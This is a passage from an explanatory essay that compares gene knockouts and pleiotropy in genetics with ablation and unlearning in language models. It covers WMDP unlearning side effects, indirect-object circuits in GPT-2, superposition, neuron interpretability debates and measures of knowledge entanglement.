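# What knockout genetics teaches about the side effects of removing knowledge from neural networks

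## Gene knockouts and the removal of knowledge from language models

A gene knockout is a permanent change to an organism's genome that stops one gene from working. Geneticists use knockouts to find out what genes do. They breed a mouse without a working copy of a gene and infer the gene's normal function from what changes in the mouse. People who study language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, use a similar method. They switch off part of a network, or train the whole network further until it loses its knowledge of some subject, and then test what else it can no longer do. Some do this to understand how the network works, and others to make it safer to release by removing knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

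Geneticists who knock out a gene and researchers who remove knowledge from a language model face the same difficulty when one removal causes several failures. The missing part may have served several purposes, or the removal may have been imprecise and damaged abilities unrelated to the target. Both causes can produce the same list of failures.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, along with a method for making a model forget the biology and cybersecurity. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion weights, the method cut accuracy from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent,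 but the model got much worse at the exam's questions on introductory virology and computer security, knowledge the method was not meant to remove.

This side effect may occur because the model uses the same internal structure for textbook virology and dangerous virology, so that removing one removes the other. The training procedure could also be at fault. To protect the rest of the model's knowledge, the researchers also trained it on Wikitext, a collection of general encyclopedia articles, but *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that with such texts the method cannot determine exactly which knowledge to keep. The exam scores are compatible with both explanations.

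The same puzzle appears in a small network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with 30 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then removed the units one at a time. Without unit 19 of the first layer, the network mostly failed on the digit 1. Without unit 12, it lost more than 80 percentage points of accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and about 30 points on 6 and 8. Meyes and colleagues concluded that unit 12 represents features that several digits share. This conclusion has some further support, because the misread images lay close together on a map that places similar images near each other. It is a sensible reading, but the later units had learned to work with unit 12's output, so removing it might have disrupted them in ways that have little to do with the shapes of digits.

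### Genes, phenotypes and knockouts

A gene is a stretch of DNA that contributes to a particular function, usually by carrying the instructions for a protein. The cell copies the gene into RNA and uses the RNA to build the protein. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022) defines an allele as one of two or more versions of the DNA sequence at a given place in the genome. An animal inherits one allele from each parent. Geneticists call the normal version the wild type and an altered version a mutant. A phenotype is any observable trait of an organism, from coat colour to whether it survives birth. The natural counterpart in a language model is any measurable ability.

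NHGRI describes two standard methods for making a knockout mouse. In the more precise one, researchers take stem cells from a mouse embryo and introduce a piece of artificial DNA whose ends match the target gene. The cell's own machinery recognises the match and swaps the artificial piece in. The researchers then inject the altered cells into early embryos, which grow into patchwork mice that lack the gene in only some tissues, and crossbreed those mice to produce a line that lacks both copies in every tissue.

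A knockdown leaves the gene in place but reduces the amount of working RNA or protein made from it, often with a short synthetic strand that binds the gene's RNA. The reduction may be partial and may wear off. In *Genetic compensation*, El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017) define a knockout more cautiously than most textbooks do, as a perturbation that "aims to" ablate a gene's function. That caution is warranted because knockouts often fail to give a clear answer. According to NHGRI, about 15 percent kill the mouse before birth, so researchers learn that the embryo needed the gene but can't see what it does in an adult. Others produce no observable change. Some also mislead researchers about humans. Mutations in p53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours, often lead to tumours in a particular set of human tissues, while mice without p53 get them in a different set.

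### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each text.

Most of the computation passes through the residual stream, a long list of numbers that the model keeps at each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The list starts as a code for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting code and everything the earlier layers have added.

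The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. If a head at the end of a sentence "attends to" a name near the beginning, it copies something about that name forward. MLP layers consist of neurons and process each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and writes the result back. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is a useful measure of how strongly the model favors one token over the other.

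Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of this average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. After removing something from a model, researchers often check perplexity on ordinary text, since a large rise suggests general damage.

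### Finding the indirect object

Several experiments on removal use one small task in one small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, sentences to complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3 percent of cases.

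It still doesn't always answer correctly. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent, because it also assigned probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), using its own prompts, reported an accuracy of 79.7 percent for GPT-2 small. How much an intervention seems to hurt this ability will depend on which of these scores a researcher chooses.

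Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which together carry out a procedure a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Some heads detect the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer attention away from it. The name-mover heads then attend from the end of the sentence to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The most important name-mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. To test whether these heads copy names, the researchers fed them names directly. The same name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

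When these three heads are missing, other heads, called backup name movers, take over the copying. Researchers still use the task partly for that reason. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, for example, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a method for finding backups and tested it first on the name movers in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues compared such narrow, detailed cases to the model organisms of biology.

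### Three ways to remove knowledge

Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, while the model runs. The component is whichever part the researcher is studying, such as a head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space. The weights don't change, so the component can be restored on the next run. Researchers interpret the results as geneticists do. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) states that if ablating a neuron significantly harms performance on a task, the neuron is considered causally important for that task. Researchers have also borrowed the vocabulary of genetics. Wang and colleagues write of "knockouts" of heads, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats "ablation" and "knockout" as synonyms. The terms are not quite equivalent, because an ablation is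 temporary and leaves the weights intact. That makes it more like a knockdown, although an ablation can silence its target completely and a knockdown often can't.

Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The researcher supplies a forget set of texts that contain the unwanted knowledge, and usually a retain set of texts on which performance should not change. Training then balances a loss on each set. Three algorithms are common.

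Gradient ascent trains a model on the usual prediction loss for the forget set with the sign flipped, so the loss falls as the model predicts those texts worse. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed this as a way to make language models forget memorised private text. The flipped loss has no lower bound, so a model that has already forgotten a passage can still lower its loss by predicting it even worse, and the updates don't shrink.

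Negative preference optimization, or NPO, uses a loss with a lower bound. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) base the loss on the ratio of the probability that the changed model gives to a forget text to the probability that the original model gave it. The loss falls with this ratio and levels off as the ratio approaches zero, so passages that the model has already forgotten have little further effect on training.

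Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal activations instead of its predictions. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as the sum of two squared distances, both measured at a chosen layer. The first is between the model's activations on forget texts and a fixed random vector, and the second is between its activations on retain texts and those of the original model. Training reduces both distances, so activations on forbidden subjects turn into noise while those on other subjects should change little. The Zephyr results came from an early version named CUT, which pushed the activations in the direction from "You are an expert at" a subject to "You are a novice at" it. NPO and RMU are still standard baselines, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its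 new algorithm with both.

The choice among these algorithms can determine how much else breaks. Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, which tests whether a model can forget the biographies of some of 200 fictional authors. Under gradient ascent alone, the model's usefulness on other material quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish. The model collapsed far more slowly under NPO, and versions of NPO that also trained on a retain set gave reasonable results even when half of the authors had to be forgotten, while earlier methods had struggled with a tenth. Both algorithms were run on the same model and biographies, so the difference in damage has to come from the algorithm. That makes it an intervention artifact, a side effect of the removal method rather than of the missing knowledge. The gibberish also resembles the mouse that dies as an embryo, because a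 researcher can learn almost nothing from the failure of any single ability when everything fails at once.

Dang and colleagues describe a subtler kind of damage. A single token from the forget set that happens to appear in an unrelated question can disrupt an unlearned model's answer.

The third way is to train a new model from scratch on everything except the forget set. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the ideal by definition, because unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Other algorithms exist because retraining a large model is usually far too expensive.

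The correspondences with genetics come out roughly as follows.

| In genetics | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Genome | Weights |
| Gene | Component |
| RNA or protein made from the gene | Activation |
| Phenotype | Measured ability |
| Wild-type animal | Original model |
| Knockdown | Ablation |
| Knockout made in a grown animal | Unlearning |
| Knockout present from conception | Training without the material |

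Unlearning reverses the order of a gene knockout experiment. A geneticist chooses a gene to disable and then finds out which traits depend on it. A researcher who makes a model unlearn virology chooses the ability to remove, then uses an algorithm to find weights whose change will remove it. Afterwards, the researcher knows which ability is gone but needs further work to find out which structure went with it.

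### Where the analogy is weak

Animals inherit genes as units, so the laboratory doesn't decide where one ends and the next begins, although a cell can make several proteins from one gene by splicing its RNA in different ways. In a network, the analyst has much more freedom to choose the units. The architecture defines heads and neurons, but nothing guarantees that one head does one job. For directions in the residual stream, there isn't even a default choice. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, so the stream's coordinates have no special standing. If an analyst treats two unrelated mechanisms as one unit and ablates them together, two abilities will fail, but the joint failure will mostly reflect the analyst's choice of boundary rather than a connection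 between the abilities.

Cells also respond to the loss of a gene. Mice that lack *Rpl22*, which codes for part of the cell's protein-making machinery, still make proteins normally. El-Brolosy and Stainier explain that the RPL22 protein ordinarily represses a closely related gene, which becomes more active and compensates when RPL22 is missing. A network with frozen weights cannot adapt in this way. After an ablation, its later layers receive a different input and compute a different output, which can look like repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this apparent repair is a fixed property of the intact network that the ablation merely exposes. A network can adapt if it is trained further, because training changes the weights. When Meyes and colleagues retrained a large image classifier after removing some of its filters, it regained most of its lost accuracy within a single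 round.

The last difference favours the network researcher, who can repeat an experiment on an identical subject. No two mice are quite alike, and a mouse can't go through the same day twice. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists this repeatability among the reasons artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can go back and record from exactly the same neurons, and colleagues elsewhere can examine a model with exactly the same weights. They can run a sentence first with a head in place and then with it ablated, and if the rest of the run is identical, any difference in the output comes from the ablation. Identical copies don't show how models vary, though. A thousand copies of GPT-2 small are still one trained model, and a head that matters in it may have no counterpart in a model trained from a different random start.

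## Pleiotropy, or several effects from one removed part

An exact rerun can prove that removing a head caused several failures without showing why there were several. Geneticists have argued for almost a century about the same problem in pleiotropy, the influence of one gene on several traits.

Pleiotropy occurs when one gene or mutation affects several traits. Mutations that cause cystic fibrosis, for example, mainly damage the lungs but also make men infertile. The geneticist Ludwig Plate defined the term in 1910, but Gregor Mendel had already described a case in his peas, which inherited brown seed coats, violet flowers and spots on the stem together. In *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, the geneticist Jianzhi Zhang (2023) points out that pleiotropy is strictly a property of mutations, because a mild mutation may disturb only part of what a gene does. By convention,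 geneticists measure a gene's pleiotropy with mutations that completely abolish its function.

### From Grüneberg to phenylketonuria

Hans Grüneberg, who studied an inherited skeletal disease in rats in the 1930s, called pleiotropy genuine if one gene made several products, and spurious if the gene made a single product that the body used in several ways or that set off a chain of events. Grüneberg (1938) wrote such a chain as X → a → b, in which gene X causes effect a, and a later causes b. Effect a may have faded by the time b appears, so someone who examines the animal only once can miss the link.

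Geneticists now accept all of these as real pleiotropy, but they still distinguish vertical pleiotropy, in which one effect causes the next, from horizontal pleiotropy, in which the effects arise independently. Sickle cell disease is an example of vertical pleiotropy. A mutation makes haemoglobin clump together, the clumps deform red blood cells, the deformed cells block small vessels, and the tissues beyond run short of blood. The human gene for αB-crystallin provides an example of horizontal pleiotropy. Some mutations in it are associated with both cataracts and heart disease, because the protein has apparently unrelated functions in the eye and the heart.

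In 1998 the worm geneticist Jonathan Hodgkin listed seven types of pleiotropy. Most distinguish ways that one gene product can serve several purposes, such as doing the same chemistry in several pathways or different chemistry in different tissues. Artefactual pleiotropy is different because it involves a single mutation that affects two unrelated neighbouring genes.

Human geneticists often use a shorter list. Pleiotropy is biological if the gene affects both traits directly, mediated if it affects one trait that then affects the other, and spurious if the gene only appears to affect both traits, for instance because a second gene nearby is responsible for one of them. Grüneberg's 1938 use of "spurious" was different because it covered real consequences of a single product.

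Phenylketonuria is an example of mediated pleiotropy. People with this inherited disease lack a working version of an enzyme that converts phenylalanine, an amino acid in dietary protein, into another amino acid. Phenylalanine therefore builds up in the blood. The excess harms the developing brain, causing intellectual disability and behavioural problems, and interferes with the production of pigment, so patients often have pale skin and hair. *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease* explains that all these symptoms result from the loss of a single catalytic activity, although a doctor who saw only the symptoms might suppose that the gene had one job in the brain and another in the skin. Treatment confirms the paper's explanation, because a child who eats very little phenylalanine from soon after birth largely escapes the brain damage, even though the enzyme is still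 missing.

The diet works as an experiment because it corrects the intermediate step and leaves the gene broken. Zhang describes a statistical version of the same test. Suppose a mutation raises the risk of high blood pressure and also shortens life. If carriers and non-carriers with the same blood pressure live equally long, the mutation shortens life only through blood pressure. If the gap in lifespan is as wide as it was before matching for blood pressure, the mutation shortens life entirely by other routes. If the gap narrows without closing, the mutation shortens life both through blood pressure and by other routes.

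Researchers can measure which traits vary together without intervening. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* measured how features of cell shape varied together among genetically identical yeast cells, and treated those correlations as the inherent relationships behind vertical pleiotropy. It found plenty of both vertical and horizontal pleiotropy. Zhang objects that the relationship between two traits is not the same as the relationship between a mutation's effects on them, which can differ from one mutation to the next. The objection also applies to language models, because two exam scores may rise and fall together across many models even if losing one ability doesn't cause the loss of the other.

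### One function in many processes, or many functions

A gene product that affects several traits may have several molecular functions, or a single function that the cell uses in several processes. The blood protein serum albumin binds fatty acids and toxic waste and also helps oxidize nitric oxide. The yeast gene *HIS7* codes for an enzyme with only one catalytic activity, but the cell needs it to make both the amino acid histidine and some of the building blocks of DNA.

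In 2006 Xionglei He and Zhang asked whether most pleiotropy in yeast comes from genes with several molecular functions or from genes with one function that has many uses. They compared genes whose loss affects growth in many environments with genes whose loss affects it in few. If multiple functions were the usual cause, the first group should have had more known molecular functions per gene. The two groups had about the same number of known functions and of protein domains. But the highly pleiotropic genes took part in more biological processes, and their proteins appeared in more parts of the cell and interacted with more partners. The researchers concluded that pleiotropy in yeast usually comes from one function with many uses.

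*Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* reports computer simulations of metabolism in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. It attributes the vast majority of the pleiotropy in these simulations to how the metabolic network is connected, and little to proteins with several functions. A simulated mutation that only weakened an enzyme often changed just some of the traits that a full knockout changed, and more traits changed as the damage got worse. A full knockout may therefore cause the largest possible number of side effects, most of which a milder change would avoid.

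The evidence from mammals is more mixed. In *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025) found that highly pleiotropic human and mouse genes also take part in more processes. In the data on human inherited disease, the median was 11 processes, against 7 for genes linked to no more than one trait. Unlike the yeast genes, these genes also had more recorded molecular functions. Mammalian proteins may be more versatile, or genes with dramatic effects may attract more research, which then finds more functions. The yeast result is good evidence that losing one function can cause broad damage, but we shouldn't assume this happens at the same rate in other organisms, let alone in neural networks.

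### How many traits a typical gene affects

Theorists long assumed that every gene affects every trait, at least slightly. Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) tested how far this holds using results from large studies that disabled or suppressed genes one at a time and measured a fixed list of traits.

| Organism | What the studies measured | Number of traits | Median number affected per gene |
|---|---|---|---|
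| Yeast | Shape and structure of the cell | 279 | 7 |
| Yeast | Growth in different environments | 22 | 2 |
| Yeast | Physiological functions recorded in the literature | 120 | 1 |
| Nematode worm | Development of the early embryo | 44 | 4 |
| Mouse | Form and physiology | 308 | 6 |

In all five data sets, most genes affected only a few traits, though a small number affected many. The links between genes and traits also fell into groups. The real networks were dozens of standard deviations more modular than networks in which the researchers had shuffled the links at random, keeping the number for each gene and each trait the same. A typical knockout thus affects a small set of traits, and traits that depend on the same gene tend to have other genes in common.

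These medians depend on what counts as a trait, and nobody has an objective rule for that. In Zhang's extreme example, a tree's height and twice its height are obviously one trait, but the lengths of a person's left arm and left leg are harder to classify. Barbitoff and colleagues had the same difficulty with human genes. In a catalogue of inherited diseases, the median gene had 11 phenotype terms, and only about 6 percent of genes had effects confined to one broad category. In data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, the median gene affected a single cluster of correlated traits. Two earlier analyses of UK Biobank data differed even more. One found signs of pleiotropy in over half of the genome, and the other, which grouped traits by how strongly they correlate, found them in 5.4 percent.

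Measurements also miss small effects. Zhang therefore considers the claim that every gene affects every trait unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always blame a negative result on a measurement that wasn't sensitive enough. The equivalent claim about a transformer is almost literally true, since setting one active neuron to zero changes the residual stream and so shifts nearly every logit slightly. A count of the abilities an ablation affects therefore means little without a minimum effect size. The count also changes if virology and medicine are scored as one subject instead of two.

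Many effects of a knockout may also be poor evidence of the gene's normal role. The yeast protein HAP4 switches on other genes as part of a complex with three partner proteins. Deleting its gene changes the activity of many other genes. According to *Decoupling gene functions from knockout effects by evolutionary analyses*, some of these changes are clustered in related cellular processes, but most are scattered. If a change results from losing the complex's function, deleting a partner's gene should also cause it. The clustered changes overlapped substantially among deletions of the four genes, but the scattered ones didn't and were mostly absent in closely related yeasts.

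*Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* extended this to 100 broadly similar genes by knocking out each one in two yeast strains. About 85 percent of the pleiotropic effects on gene activity were not conserved between the strains. The conserved effects tended to be functionally related to the deleted gene, while the rest appeared to be ad hoc responses to its absence.

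Researchers could apply the same check to neural networks by ablating several heads of one circuit separately, or by making the same removal in models trained from different random starts. They could then put more trust in the side effects that recur. An effect that appears in only one model is still real, and that model's users will notice it, but it is poor evidence about how the removed ability and the affected one are related in general.

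### Unrelated contents in one component

A network component can affect several abilities because it encodes unrelated kinds of information, much as albumin has several functions. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such cases led Anthropic (2023) to conclude that the neuron is not a natural unit for humans trying to understand a network.

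The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. With enough neurons, many directions can be nearly perpendicular. This works if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

A layer of two neurons is enough to show both the trick and its cost. Suppose the layer has to represent three concepts, a, b and c. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

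a = (1, 0), b = (−1/2, √3/2), c = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction and setting any negative result to zero. If only b is present, the dot product is 1 for b and −1/2 for both a and c, so the readings for a and c become zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts without error, as long as only one concept is present at a time.

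Setting the first neuron to zero removes only the direction that represents a. But b becomes (0, √3/2), so its reading falls from 1 to 3/4, and the reading for c falls by the same amount. The ablation weakens both concepts even though their only connection with a is that they share its two neurons.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose the same two neurons represent only two concepts, with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These directions are perpendicular, but each neuron responds to both concepts. Setting one neuron to zero halves both readings, while removing one concept's direction leaves the other concept intact. A researcher could therefore avoid the side effect by removing a direction instead of a neuron. With three concepts in two dimensions, removing any one direction can't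 eliminate one concept and fully spare the other two.

If removing one part has several effects because that part held unrelated concepts, the abilities that fail together should have no subject in common. Which concepts share a part should also be largely an accident of training, since a network could pack them in many almost equally good ways. A second model trained from a different starting point would probably combine different ones.

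### One content in many tasks

A network can also use the same content for several tasks, as yeast does with the *HIS7* enzyme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes such a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. The neuron pushes the model towards the token "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel.

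This neuron responds to prompts about computer security and scripture, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it supplies "John". Switching it off to make the model forget hacking tools would also weaken the answer about the Gospel. More precise targeting wouldn't help, because both answers use the same contribution. The side effects should extend to any other question where the neuron supplies "John", including questions that nobody thought to test.

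The name-mover heads in GPT-2 small are probably another example, since they copy whatever name they attend to. Removing them could therefore impair a task with no indirect object if that task relies on them to copy a name.

Mediated side effects occur because one ability depends on the result of another. For example, a model might name the capital of the state that contains Dallas by first retrieving the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. If an intervention removes the first fact, the model may get the question wrong even though it can still name the capital of every state.

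A researcher can test for this by supplying what is missing, as doctors do when they treat phenylketonuria. If a prompt that mentions Texas restores the right answer, the knowledge of capitals has survived. If the model still fails, the intervention has probably damaged something else as well. *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis* describes the same problem in worms, where the loss of one function can cause an early defect that leads to many others as cells divide and migrate.

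### How often neurons mix contents

Until recently most researchers assumed that arbitrary mixtures were normal. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find the cases that first convinced the field, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. The news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises his new reading of the cat-and-car neuron, which is that it detects a V shape common to both. The neuron would then have one content with two uses. Switching it off would still harm the recognition of both cats and cars, so his reading changes only the explanation of the damage.

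Cammarata gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

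He argues that much of what remains arises when a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron looks arbitrary to someone who sees only its final state. If most mixtures arise this way, removing a neuron should mainly damage abilities related to its main function, even when the relation is no longer obvious.

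His percentages are less certain than they look, as he acknowledges. They depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. Geneticists have the same difficulty in counting traits. Others doubt the larger conclusion. The news article quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside the best models.

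*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides a more direct test because it examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. The output measure is more useful for predicting side effects, since ablating a neuron removes its contribution. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a single fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

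Researchers who distrusted neurons as units of analysis had been training sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as those learned features.

This work makes arbitrary mixing a weaker default explanation for side effects than it was in 2023, but it doesn't show that side effects are rare. Even a neuron with a single job can take part in many tasks, each of which may need many other neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change a large number of neurons before a model answered a factual question wrongly. Most of these neurons represented ideas connected with the fact, so an intervention strong enough to remove the fact will probably disturb related facts that use some of the same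 neurons.

Measurements of how many neurons a model needs at once support the same conclusion. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

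inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models of different sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number it needed for each token was about twenty times as high. This says nothing directly about whether each neuron has one job. It does suggest that in a large model any one prediction draws on many neurons, which gives two abilities more opportunities to overlap.

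### Memorised text and arithmetic

These explanations are most useful when a side effect is unexpected, as in one case involving arithmetic. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues tried to stop language models from reciting passages of their training data. They edited the weights using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

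Curvature averaged over many texts is high along directions that many of those texts depend on. A direction that matters only for reciting one passage has low average curvature, because a change along it hardly affects the loss on anything else. The researchers therefore kept the high-curvature directions and removed low-curvature ones. The edited models recited much less, including passages that nobody had specifically targeted. They mostly kept their general logical reasoning and could still answer questions from a text in the prompt, but they became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without such a text.

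Language models may do arithmetic by memory, retrieving "7 × 8 = 56" much as they retrieve a line of a poem. If so, the edit removed a mechanism that arithmetic and recitation share.

Merullo and colleagues instead propose that arithmetic relies on specialised directions in the weights that few other tasks use, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum. If so, an edit that removes rarely used directions will remove those for arithmetic along with those for recitation, even though the two abilities have nothing else in common. The nearest genetic parallel is a deletion that takes out two neighbouring genes. A method that chose directions by a different criterion might separate the two abilities.

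Arithmetic might also just be fragile. An argument or a summary with a small error can still be usable, but one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. Almost any disturbance of the weights might then hurt arithmetic first, and the loss would be an intervention artifact.

Merullo and colleagues have some evidence against the last possibility, general fragility. Scores tended to fall more on tasks that activated the removed directions more strongly, which general fragility alone would not predict. This doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, since both imply that arithmetic uses the removed directions.

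One of their printed samples shows how hard it is to tell these losses apart. The original model continued a column of numbers with 018, 028, 038, 048, 058 and 068, while the edited model wrote 019, 029, 039, 049, 059 and 071. The edited model may have lost its place in a memorised list, or it may have become slightly worse at adding ten. A useful next test would use sums with numbers too long for the model to have seen them in training, and would compare this edit with one that changes the weights by the same amount along other rarely used directions. If only the original edit harmed the new sums, neither fragility nor the loss of memorised answers would be a likely cause.

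## Shared representation and whether it causes side effects

In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, performance tended to drop more on tasks that made heavier use of the removed directions. Similarly, studies of unlearning often find that a model loses more of its other knowledge the closer that knowledge is to the forget set. The usual explanation is entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure in a model. If a model uses much of the same structure for biology and medicine, removing biology should hurt medicine more than music. This is plausible, but similar subjects have much else in common, so the pattern alone doesn't show that shared structure caused the damage.

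Early work inferred entanglement from the damage that removal caused. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the test with fictional authors, used "knowledge entanglement" for a model's tendency to lose other knowledge along with the target. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5 percent of the fictional authors, its performance dropped sharply on the remaining ones and less on real authors. The term only names this damage. To explain it, researchers need to measure entanglement before they remove anything.

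### Measuring entanglement

Most measures compare a model's activations on two sets of examples. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed an entanglement score that divides the spread within the two sets by the separation between them:

ES = (V_R + V_S) / ½(d_R² + d_S²)

Here V_R is the average squared distance of the retain examples from their own mean, and V_S is the same for the forget examples. d_R and d_S are the distances from each set's mean to the mean of all the examples.

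Suppose each activation is a single number. The retain examples are at −3 and −1, and the forget examples are at 1 and 3. Each set has a spread of 1, and each mean is 2 from the overall mean of 0, so the score is (1 + 1) / (½(4 + 4)) = 0.5. If the retain examples move to −2 and 0 and the forget examples to 0 and 2, the spreads stay the same but the distance between the means halves, so the score quadruples to 2.

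The two sets can have a low score and still use the same parts of the network, because the same weights can produce two groups of activations that lie far apart.

Zhao and colleagues used the score to build forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement, then ran several unlearning algorithms on image classifiers. Every algorithm did worse when entanglement was high, especially those that train the model on wrong labels. This is better evidence than passive observation because the researchers chose the sets. But they chose them by sorting images by distance from the average activation, so the sets also differed in the kinds of images they contained, and some kinds may be harder to forget for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues also found that unlearning is harder when the model has memorised the forget examples more strongly.

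In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) defined an overlap coefficient for image generators, κ, as the fraction of a concept's region in activation space that other concepts also occupy. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they estimated κ at 0.89 for dogs, which overlap heavily with puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for castles. The estimate depends on when they measure it during image generation. For castles, it was 0.27 at the halfway point but 0.77 at an earlier step.

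They also proved a lower bound on the disturbance to other concepts:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

In this formula, γ is the average shift in the activations for other concepts, ε is the highest probability that the edited model still draws the target, and L limits how quickly the output can change as the activations change. If κ is above zero, no method can erase a concept perfectly and leave all the others unchanged.

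The proof relies on the strong assumption that successful erasure shifts the activations for every prompt in the target's region, including prompts for other concepts in the overlap. The spread of the disturbance is therefore partly assumed rather than proved. Wang and colleagues did check the assumption for one target, horses, with six methods.

Their experiments fit the bound. On average, none of thirteen methods removed the target from more than 90 percent of the images whose prompts named it while scoring above 80 for neighbouring concepts. The original model scores 100 on this scale. STEREO, the method that damaged neighbours most, scored 32 for them after erasing castles and 2 after erasing dogs, but dogs and castles differ in many ways besides κ. Five further targets showed the same downward trend for each of the four methods tested, but none of those correlations was statistically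 significant by itself.

### Why nearby knowledge suffers more

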